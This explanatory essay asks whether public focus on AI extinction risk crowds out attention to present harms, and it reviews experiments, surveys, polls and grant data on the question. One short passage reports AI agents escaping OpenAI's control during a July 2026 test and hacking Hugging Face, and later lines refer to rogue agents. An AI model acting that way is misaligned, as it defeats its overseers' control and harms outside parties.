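# Does focusing on one AI risk crowd out others? Setting priorities when risk models may be wrong

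## What does it mean for one AI risk to crowd out another?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harms ranging from wrongful arrests to, as some researchers fear, human extinction. The people trying to prevent these harms share limited money, staff and political attention, and they disagree about how to divide them. Critics often complain that heavy emphasis on one risk, usually extinction, crowds out the others, leaving them neglected.

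The dispute became prominent in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement, signed by many academics and technology executives, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In June the editors of the journal *Nature* responded to such warnings in "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", an editorial that the philosopher Huw Price quotes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). They called the extinction warnings fearmongering and said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies attract investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, stated the complaint more precisely in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an essay that AIPressRoom reposted. She wrote that playing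 down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%. *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, published in The Nation, replied that speculation about runaway machines helps people avoid thinking about machines that obey. Within a week of the resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, and the science writer Philip Ball (2026) published *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. The distraction hypothesis, which these critics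 share with *Nature*'s editors, is that talk of AI causing human extinction draws concern away from harms AI causes now.

### The kinds of risk in dispute

*Present harms* are harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, fake intimate images and unfair dismissal. For example, Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta spent nearly a week in jail because a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a purse thief in a state he had never visited. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini cite his case in an essay in The Boston Globe.

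*Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to do harm. For example, Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, told the magazine WIRED that tools for planning scientific experiments could also help someone develop a dangerous pathogen. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises WIRED's panel of experts in Romanian.

*Misalignment* means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* presents the episode as the first in a series of such incidents that summer.

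*Power concentration* means a small group using AI to gain control that others cannot check. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told the same WIRED panel that the race between the United States and China and the race between companies are both fights for domination. The winner of either race could gain this kind of control.

These labels overlap because they sort harms by different features. "Present" describes when a harm happens, "misuse" and "misalignment" describe its cause, and "power concentration" describes the result. A thief who clones an executive's voice, for example, is both misusing AI and causing a present harm. *Existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, can also fall under several labels, since it might come from a pathogen, a misaligned system or a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Some dangers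 fit none of the four labels well. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, also on the WIRED panel, worries about unreliable AI in nuclear operations, which could cause a catastrophe even if nobody misused it and it had no aims of its own.

So anyone who counts money or news stories by category has to decide which category the voice-cloning thief belongs in, and that choice can change the result.

### Three complaints

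The most common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Nature*'s editors and Buolamwini make this complaint, as do Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, who asked readers to turn from science fiction to today's problems. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, writing in *Scientific American*, listed wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography as the real threat. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, argued that talk of future autonomous machines and talk of geopolitical rivalry together push discrimination and corporate power into the background. Her remarks, made to CNN, appear in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*.

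There are two separate claims here. One is that extinction from AI is a fantasy. If that is right, any attention it gets is wasted, whether or not present harms get less attention as a result. The other is that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, which could be true even if the extinction risk were real. Buolamwini separates the two claims. She writes that she does not oppose preventing fatal AI systems, and she supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Harding and Kirk-Giannini separate them too. Both were fellows at the Center for AI Safety and took the extinction statement seriously, but they warned in their Boston Globe essay against using larger risks to divert attention from harms people suffer today.

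The reverse complaint is that attention to present harms displaces work on catastrophic risks. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe both camps' grievances in *Views on AI aren't binary*, and report that researchers worried about uncontrollable AI see exclusive work on today's algorithmic harms as something like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, came close to this view in 2023. When a CNN interviewer asked why he had not spoken up for Gebru in 2020, he answered that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. Hinton was ranking the risks. His answer would be a complaint about displacement only if he also claimed that work on bias uses up effort that would otherwise go to preventing a takeover.

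A less familiar complaint is that attention to misalignment displaces attention to other catastrophes. Price quotes a Washington Post article citing critics who accuse the extinction camp of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asks why the Center's statement singled out extinction when AI poses other risks to whole societies and when pandemics, nuclear war and climate change are already pressing. Khlaaf also objects that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers go without the rigorous evaluation they need. None of them says outright that misalignment research has taken resources from, say, defence against engineered pathogens. Few people openly make that claim, though it is the one that matters most to a funder who already accepts that catastrophes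 deserve priority.

Marcus makes a different claim that is easily confused with crowding out. He argues that every warning of doom leads investors to put in billions more, and that the warnings have therefore enriched the leading AI companies and concentrated power in them. If he is right, talk of extinction makes another risk worse, which could happen even if power concentration received more attention than ever. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues the opposite, that warnings invite hearings and pauses that threaten the companies' revenue and share sales. Neither account includes measurements of the effect it describes.

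People with no interest in present harms have also used the word "distraction". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent human-level AI a distraction. He spoke for a camp that fears overregulation. The claim that something is a distraction is incomplete unless the speaker says what people would otherwise pay attention to.

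### Price's reply to *Nature*

The fullest answer to the *Nature* editorial came from Price, first in a paper with Matthew Connelly. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023) accused the editors of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. Price's own later version sums up the argument as "big bang, low bar", meaning that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

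Price states the rule in words, but a simple formula shows why it works. If acting on a warning costs *c* and would avert a disaster that costs *L*, then on expected cost alone the warning deserves action whenever the probability that it is right is greater than *c*/*L*. A disaster a thousand times worse therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of a thousand.

Price therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to set aside an extinction risk. Criminal courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake, and with extinction the serious mistake is to dismiss a real danger. In considering how sure someone would have to be to do so, he recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle, while the engineers Richard Feynman surveyed after the *Challenger* explosion put the risk nearer one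 in 100. For AI he suggests the standard of commercial aviation, which has roughly 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year. That is a risk of about one in 10 million per flight, which he offers as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the species.

Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI disaster. He replies that risk managers usually work with contested expert judgement and have to choose anyway. The second is that the rule would forbid almost everything, since anyone can claim that a huge disaster has some tiny probability. Price accepts this as a general problem but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are far from tiny. This reply depends heavily on those experts, so it is weaker if Big Technology is right that figures like Hubinger's are guesswork with a percentage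 attached.

The argument succeeds against the advice in *Nature*'s headline, because telling people to stop talking about a risk requires near-certainty that the risk is negligible, and the editors had no such certainty. But a low bar only settles whether a risk deserves a hearing. It does little to help a funder choose between the hundredth researcher on misalignment and the fifth on something else. Engineered pathogens and AI failures in nuclear operations also clear the bar, so it lends no special support to misalignment. Price himself wants a community that works on both present and future risks, and says that choosing only one would tie one hand behind our back. He grants that time and money are finite, but leaves open whether talk of extinction in fact takes anything away from present harms.

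### Which resource runs short?

Buolamwini's sentence mentions resources and legislative attention together, but these are separate things that run short in separate ways.

Public concern may have almost no limit. The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor as saying that 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That figure doesn't measure whether those voters worry any less about deepfakes, a question researchers have tried to answer with survey experiments. News space is more limited. A broadcast has a fixed length, so an interview with Coxon takes up minutes that might have gone to a victim of wrongful arrest. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* publicises a paper by ethicists who, for this reason, direct their complaint partly at reporters.

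Lawmakers' time is also limited, though one bill can address several harms, as some 2026 laws do. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* reports that Gebru worries about legislators' haste as much as their neglect. She says the time between a company's technical announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps shrinking, and that rushed bills are badly written.

Total funding can grow, because a new cause may attract donors who would never have funded the old one. It is harder to increase the number of skilled researchers because training takes years, and someone who works full time on misalignment cannot also audit hiring software. Bristow and colleagues report that critics of the extinction camp see an imbalance in both funding and researchers. These critics also say the camp has been more successful at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential posts.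 Some in the extinction camp dispute that any imbalance exists.

Because the resources have different limits, a result for one is weak evidence about the others. Voters could grow more worried about every AI risk while the only senator who cares about AI spends the whole session on one bill. A foundation could keep its grants for work on discrimination steady while the best graduate students choose other topics. The resources affect one another, since worried voters can persuade legislators to act and grants can pay to train researchers, but these effects are slow and often don't happen.

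### Compared with what?

*Crowding out* happens when increased attention or resources for one risk leave another with less than it would otherwise have had. This is hard to establish because nobody observes what the other risk would have received without that increase.

Suppose donors spend $100 million a year on AI risks, including $60 million on present harms. Then the risk of extinction becomes news, total spending rises to $300 million, and present harms get $90 million. Their share has fallen from 60% to 30%, but their budget has grown by half. Whether extinction crowded them out depends on how much they would have received without the news. If AI products were spreading so fast that present harms would have attracted $120 million anyway, the news cost them $30 million. If they would have attracted only $70 million, it brought them an extra $20 million. Present harms get $90 million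 in both cases, so neither their smaller share nor their larger budget shows whether they were crowded out.

Timing can also mislead, because a striking new AI system raises interest in extinction and job losses together. Interest in both can grow even if interest in one is reducing interest in the other. Individual episodes are hard to interpret too. In June 2023, the month of the *Nature* editorial, Buolamwini joined President Biden at a closed-door roundtable and raised facial recognition in policing, according to TIME's *Joy Buolamwini*. Present harms clearly had a hearing at the highest level, but the meeting doesn't show whether, without the extinction statement, she would have had more of the president's time or no invitation at all.

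Focusing on an AI risk may also take resources from problems outside AI. If a foundation pays for extinction research by cutting its malaria grants, malaria work loses funding while work on algorithmic discrimination is unaffected. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* raises a similar worry about problems such as pandemics, war and climate change.

Crowding out, even when proven, is not necessarily a mistake. Moving some effort from discrimination to extinction could be the correct choice if Hubinger's estimate is right, but it is a waste if the estimate is badly wrong. Whether the move is justified depends on a *risk model*, an account of how AI could cause a given harm, how likely that is and what would reduce it. Bristow and colleagues think disagreement about the likelihood of uncontrollable AI contributes to the argument over whether resources are zero-sum (one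 side's gain must be the other's loss). That would explain why the argument so rarely depends on evidence about resources.

### Crowding in

The opposite possibility is *crowding in*, where increased attention or resources for one risk lead to an increase for another. Alarm about extinction might draw reporters, voters and donors to AI, where they then learn about its other harms. Two articles from the autumn of 2026 suggest that this may happen. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* uses the extinction warnings to ask why private companies should hold so much power over the human future. Even the essay in The Nation that complains of distraction opens with Coxon's resignation, then turns to reports that the Israeli army used an AI tool to draw up kill lists in Gaza. The extinction story gave the writer an occasion to discuss a present harm,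 though the essay might have appeared anyway, with more room for Gaza.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini trace both kinds of harm to companies that put their own interests first and rush products to market, which is a reason to expect crowding in. A law that slowed the rush could help with both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argue that work on current problems could help prevent extinction threats. But rules on how police use facial recognition, which might have kept Reid out of jail, would do nothing to stop agents from escaping a test.

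Attention to one risk doesn't necessarily spread to others that share its remedy. A law against one harm can reduce another that nobody is discussing, so a neglected risk can shrink even as attention to it falls. Crowding out and crowding in can also happen at the same time in different places. For example, talk of extinction could push present harms off the evening news while bringing them new money from donors who had never thought about AI.

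## Does hearing about one risk make people worry less about others?

Researchers can test the distraction hypothesis by showing warnings of extinction to a random subset of ordinary readers, then asking everyone about AI's other harms. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before collecting any data. Most of their results support the title's claim, with one exception.

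### Three experiments with headlines

Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with a few opening lines, and a control group read nothing. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's covered immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's covered AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across groups.

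In Study 1 (February 2024), 3,000 Americans rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given harm. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. So in Study 2 (May 2024), they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately about *likelihood*, the chance of the harm occurring within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it did. In Study 3 (June 2024), 4,800 Americans rated all three.

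Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. With the usual cut-off of 5%, three or four of the 69 tests would pass by luck even if the headlines had no effects. Adjusted p-values are higher than the raw ones to allow for the number of tests. The extinction headlines changed the ratings as follows.

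| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
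| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, though the effect is clear only on the five-point scale. Six of the seven remaining numbers are positive, whereas they should be negative if this extra concern came at the expense of concern about immediate harms. Only the Study 1 result passes the adjusted test, so this is weak evidence that concern spreads from one AI risk to another, but it does not support the distraction hypothesis.

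The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, the largest change on any of the ten-point scales. It was highly significant before adjustment but narrowly missed the 5% cut-off afterwards. The fall is psychologically plausible, since a biased hiring tool may seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But in Study 3 the same rating rose slightly. The difference between the two results is larger than sampling error would usually produce, so something other than chance may explain it. Half the participants in Study 2 were British. Each participant in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while participants in Study 3 rated all of them. Nobody has established whether either difference affected the results.

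In Study 3, participants also started out believing that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising because existential harm could mean extinction. Perhaps people who doubt that a disaster will happen don't think very hard about how bad it would be.

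### What the experiments leave open

In their results, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. This is more cautious than their title, and it is a weaker claim than saying there is no distraction. An experiment can miss a real effect because it has too few participants or its measurements are too noisy. To show that an effect is absent, researchers have to show that any effect they might have missed is too small to matter.

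Study 3's published result for impact, a rise of 0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, implies a margin of error of nearly 0.3 points either way. The true effect in that setting could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. This range excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not a fall of 0.1 or 0.2. A fall of that size would be small on a ten-point scale, but not compared with the 0.31 by which the same headlines raised the rating for existential capability. The comparison matters because a treatment that adds so little concern about extinction can't displace much concern about anything else.

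The experiments also showed people only five headlines, while critics such as Buolamwini complain about years of coverage. Participants in 2024 had already lived through a year of extinction warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more headlines on people who had probably met the idea before. Participants answered soon after reading, so their answers would not show effects that build up or wear off over months.

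The experiments also left out the competition that worries the critics. News space is limited, but nobody in the extinction group had to give up another story to read about extinction, and the control group read nothing. Participants didn't have to choose when rating harms either, since they could give both kinds a ten. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures in the earlier studies, but they base their test of the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. So the experiments are decent evidence that a brief warning of extinction doesn't make people care much less about other harms, but hardly any evidence about what happens when stories about extinction dominate the news.

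### A finite pool of worry, or of attention?

Psychologists studied this problem long before people worried about chatbots, mostly in connection with climate change. In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber developed the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, which holds that people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, she uses it to explain why American concern about climate change dropped after the attacks of September 2001 and again in the financial crash of 2008. Weber also warned, in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, that people who raise alarm about global warming should take care not to lower concern about other risks. Her warning is very close to the distraction hypothesis about AI.

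A related idea, the *finite pool of attention*, is that paying more attention to one threat leaves less for others. This differs from a limit on worry, since a parent who hasn't thought about house fires all week may be as afraid of them as ever. If only attention is finite, a new threat can push an old one out of conversation without making anyone less afraid of it.

COVID-19 gave researchers a chance to test whether a new worry reduces concern about climate change, because it arrived suddenly, frightened nearly everyone, and had nothing to do with public opinion on the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of their four questions about how serious climate change is did not change significantly.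 On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

Yet people talked about climate change much less during the pandemic. Among tweets with a UK location, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Extra tweets about COVID would lower that share by raising the total, but only about 1.5% of the tweets mentioned the virus, too few to explain by themselves a drop of more than half. The fall was steeper on Facebook in the US. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) counted every link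 that users shared and found that sharing of climate stories dropped by 80% in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires, then fell again.

Between the British survey's two rounds, school strikes over the climate, huge fires in Australia and a new British commitment to net-zero emissions might have raised concern about climate change by about as much as the virus lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this. Only 3% of respondents said that they or a relative had joined the school strikes, and respondents who had heard of the strikes, the fires and similar events changed their views no differently from anyone else. Still, a survey with two rounds can't show what concern would have been without the pandemic.

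Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked worry and attention together in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. Their 2020 paper, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, had presented early results from six cities, using about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As COVID-19 cases rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about both increased. People who grew more worried about the virus also tended to grow more worried about the climate. Psychologists call this *affect generalisation*, where fear of one thing makes other things seem more frightening. Seeing the two threats as similar explained only part of the link.

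Another result from the same research matters more for AI. Attention to the economy and unemployment rose along with attention to COVID-19, presumably because the virus was putting people out of work. The threats that lost attention were unrelated to the virus. Extinction and job losses from AI are at least related, because the same companies and products might cause both, so a story about one can easily turn into a story about the other. Climate change had no such connection with the virus, and if anything the pandemic was more likely to displace other worries than talk of extinction is.

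### Cases where worry seemed to fall

Other researchers think people have a limited capacity for worry. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), the political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh analysed nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021. As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted less about climate change and expressed less fear and anger when they did. A later analysis of nearly 24 million posts, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), reports the same result with each of three word lists for detecting emotion. It also controls for news coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 American election. The effect was strongest in 2020 and faded over the next two years.

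This is better evidence for the finite pool of worry than a count of tweets, because it reflects how people write about the climate as well as how often. But the people posting about the climate may have changed. If the most anxious users switched to posting about the virus, the remaining climate posts would be calmer even if no individual was less worried. Sisco and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same people over time.

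Air pollution is a useful comparison because, unlike climate change, people can see it and feel it when they breathe. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, compared a 2018–2019 survey of 508 Nanjing residents with a 2022 survey of 500. The later group rated the health risk from smog significantly lower. The air had become cleaner and trust in the government's ability to control pollution had grown, but neither change accounted for the drop. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, local posts about COVID-19 overtook posts about air pollution early in 2020.

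Here worry about an existing hazard does seem to have fallen, but the evidence is shaky. The two surveys covered different people, and the first used face-to-face interviews while the second was online. People may well admit to different fears to an interviewer than in an online form. Liu and colleagues adjusted for differences between the samples and checked that the questions worked the same way both times, but they say the design can't establish strict cause and effect.

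They also use the World Risk Poll, which asks people in more than 100 countries to name the greatest risk to their safety in daily life. The share who named a health risk rose from 14.67% in 2019 to 19.57% in 2021, while the share who named pollution fell from 0.62% to 0.38%. These figures can't show whether worry is finite, because each person may name only one risk. When a larger share names one risk, a smaller share is left to name the others, even if everyone fears those as much as before.

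In wartime Ukraine, by contrast, people who said the war had changed their lives most were more likely to be highly worried about extreme weather. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 adults from the autumn of 2023. Respondents rated how much the war had changed their lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change within three years. Just over half answered 10 on the war. Of these, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather, compared with 44% of those who answered 5 or less. After adjusting for age, sex and place of residence, the odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times as great among those who answered 10 as among those who answered 5 or less. People who answered between 6 and 9 did not differ reliably from those who answered 5 or less.

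If war doesn't use up the pool of worry, other risks seem unlikely to. But this was a single survey with no figures from before the invasion, and anxious people might give high answers to both questions regardless of what had happened to them. The war had also damaged the environment directly, for example through the destruction of the Kakhovka dam, and Błaszczyk and Dyczek concede that respondents may not have separated such damage from climate change.

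### Why attention moves more easily than worry

Most of these results are consistent with new threats easily drawing attention away from older ones but only occasionally reducing worry about them. Every team that counted posts or shared links found a large fall in attention to the older threat or a shift towards the new one. The teams that questioned the same people more than once found that worry held steady or rose. The evidence that worry fell comes from the tone of tweets and from comparing different groups of Nanjing residents. In both cases, a change in whose views were measured could explain at least some of the fall.

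Hearing about one risk might make people worry less about others because time spent reading about a virus can't be spent reading about the climate. A worry can return after months, though, when somebody mentions the subject.

When a pollster asks how serious climate change is, respondents think about it for as long as they take to answer, which may undo the displacement that researchers are looking for. Tweets and web searches record what people turn to without prompting. Surveys could therefore correctly show that people still care about climate change, even if critics are right that people have stopped thinking about it in ordinary life. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were also prompted, since they had to consider AI's immediate harms when the next question was about them.

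People who stay worried about a risk may also become less willing to support action on it. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less when a message mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression than when it was about the climate alone. They also cite an experiment by Rinscheid and Koos in which the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action. The results are mixed, so people who remain worried about deepfakes may not press as hard as before for a law against them.

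### Do worries about different AI risks rise together?

Polls in 2026 show little sign that alarm about extinction has reduced concern about AI's other harms. If it had, that concern should have weakened or at least stalled as the warnings grew louder. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey in which 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. The share of all adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52%, up from 37% in 2021, though most of the increase among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years.

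Concern about extinction has also grown, but only in part of the population. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity, and 61% are now. Conservatives have barely moved, from 45% to 44%. If worry about extinction displaced other worries, the left should now be less worried than the right about AI in general. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. This is some evidence against displacement, though the comparison is loose because Democrats and liberals are not quite the same people and "the risks of AI" may include extinction.

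Individuals who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a mid-September survey of 2,051 American adults, in which people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. Most respondents worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. CBS News found that views did not closely follow party, which appears to conflict with YouGov's figures from the same month. The pollsters asked different questions, and the gap between parties may depend on whether they ask how serious the risks are or what AI will do.

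None of this proves that worrying about one risk makes people worry more about others. AI's progress between 2023 and 2026 could have raised every concern, even if fear of extinction made people worry less about other risks than they otherwise would have. Pessimistic people will also report more worry about every risk, so worries can be correlated even if none affects the others.

More Americans were still worried about people misusing AI than about misaligned AI, even when misalignment was in the headlines. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September after weeks of news about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when they had to choose which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and only 33% chose autonomous agents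 doing so.

Warnings about extinction may simply be a poor way to mobilise people. For *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The three organisations want public pressure for regulation, and they conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms to get it. Their strategy relies on crowding in, where worry about jobs and children creates demand for rules that would reduce AI's risks more broadly. The test covers only the first step, whether people respond to messages about everyday harms.

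## Has talk of extinction displaced other AI harms in lawmaking and public debate?

Talk of extinction could displace other harms from laws and news coverage, whatever its effect on individual worry. Late in 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, made the first systematic attempt to check whether it had. He examined government policy, Google searches, the Twitter followers of people who campaign on present harms, grants to their organisations, and the history of environmentalism. He thought each kind of evidence was weak alone, but that together they gave some reason to believe present harms had not lost attention or money. Grunewald disclosed that his own work was closer to that of people concerned about extinction.

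### Grunewald's evidence

The main American policy of the period was President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which is evidence that talk of extinction had not driven out other concerns. Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The bills are weaker evidence than the order, because introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort, while the order gave federal agencies work to do.

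The search data are harder to interpret, because a new chatbot can raise interest in every AI risk at once. Grunewald therefore used a causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what. He assumed that general interest in AI drives searches about both extinction and other AI risks, adjusted for it, and estimated how extra interest in extinction affected interest in the other risks. His data began in January 2022 and were measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each series usually varies. The table gives six of his 14 results. Its last column compares the period after extinction became news in spring 2023 with the months between ChatGPT's release and that spring.

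| Search topic | Estimated effect of a one-unit rise in interest in extinction | 95% interval | Actual change in searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
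| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

The interval excludes zero for only four of the 14 topics. The estimated effect on search interest is negative for copyright and AI ethics, and positive for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League. Copyright has the largest estimated loss, but actual searches for it rose by 1.3 units, so the model's estimate is that they would have risen further without the talk of extinction. Copyright is also a poor test, as Grunewald concedes, because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI.

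The estimates are right only if nothing besides general interest in AI affects searches for both extinction and the other topic, which is unlikely. Bender was a prominent critic of the extinction warnings, so coverage of them might quote her and lead readers to look her up. The 0.4 for Bender could reflect interest in the argument about extinction, with no extra interest in wrongful arrests or surveillance. The Twitter data have the same problem. Campaigners on present harms gained followers at least as fast during the extinction coverage as before it, but two of those whose numbers jumped were Bender and Meredith Whittaker, who had called the extinction story a ghost story. Some people probably followed them because they criticized the extinction warnings.

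Grants are better evidence, because they pay directly for work on harms such as discrimination. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its annual support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 over the same period. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on present harms, but they did not give a deadline. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, however, so staff may have planned the August awards before extinction became news. The recipients might also have received more if extinction had drawn less attention.

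The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. An air-pollution expert whom Grunewald cites didn't think climate change had overshadowed air pollution, though campaigners could complain that it has, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Rich countries turned to climate change after getting their air pollution under control, and poor countries kept paying attention to theirs.

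All this evidence ends within months of the extinction statement, before any American state had passed a law on catastrophic AI risk. Grunewald accepts that his grant data make only the most severe and immediate damage implausible. He also came to think the question of distraction unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would stop arguing about it. He may be right that they would, but a campaigner who knew the exact size of every risk would still need to know whether publicising one would push another off the agenda.

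### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Critics rarely spell out how talk of extinction is supposed to distract from other AI harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use articles and interviews to reconstruct the reasoning as a two-premise argument, which they call the Distraction Argument.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
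   - Hype and investment in AI increase.
   - Technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians focus legislation on possible future developments.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

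If both premises are true, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

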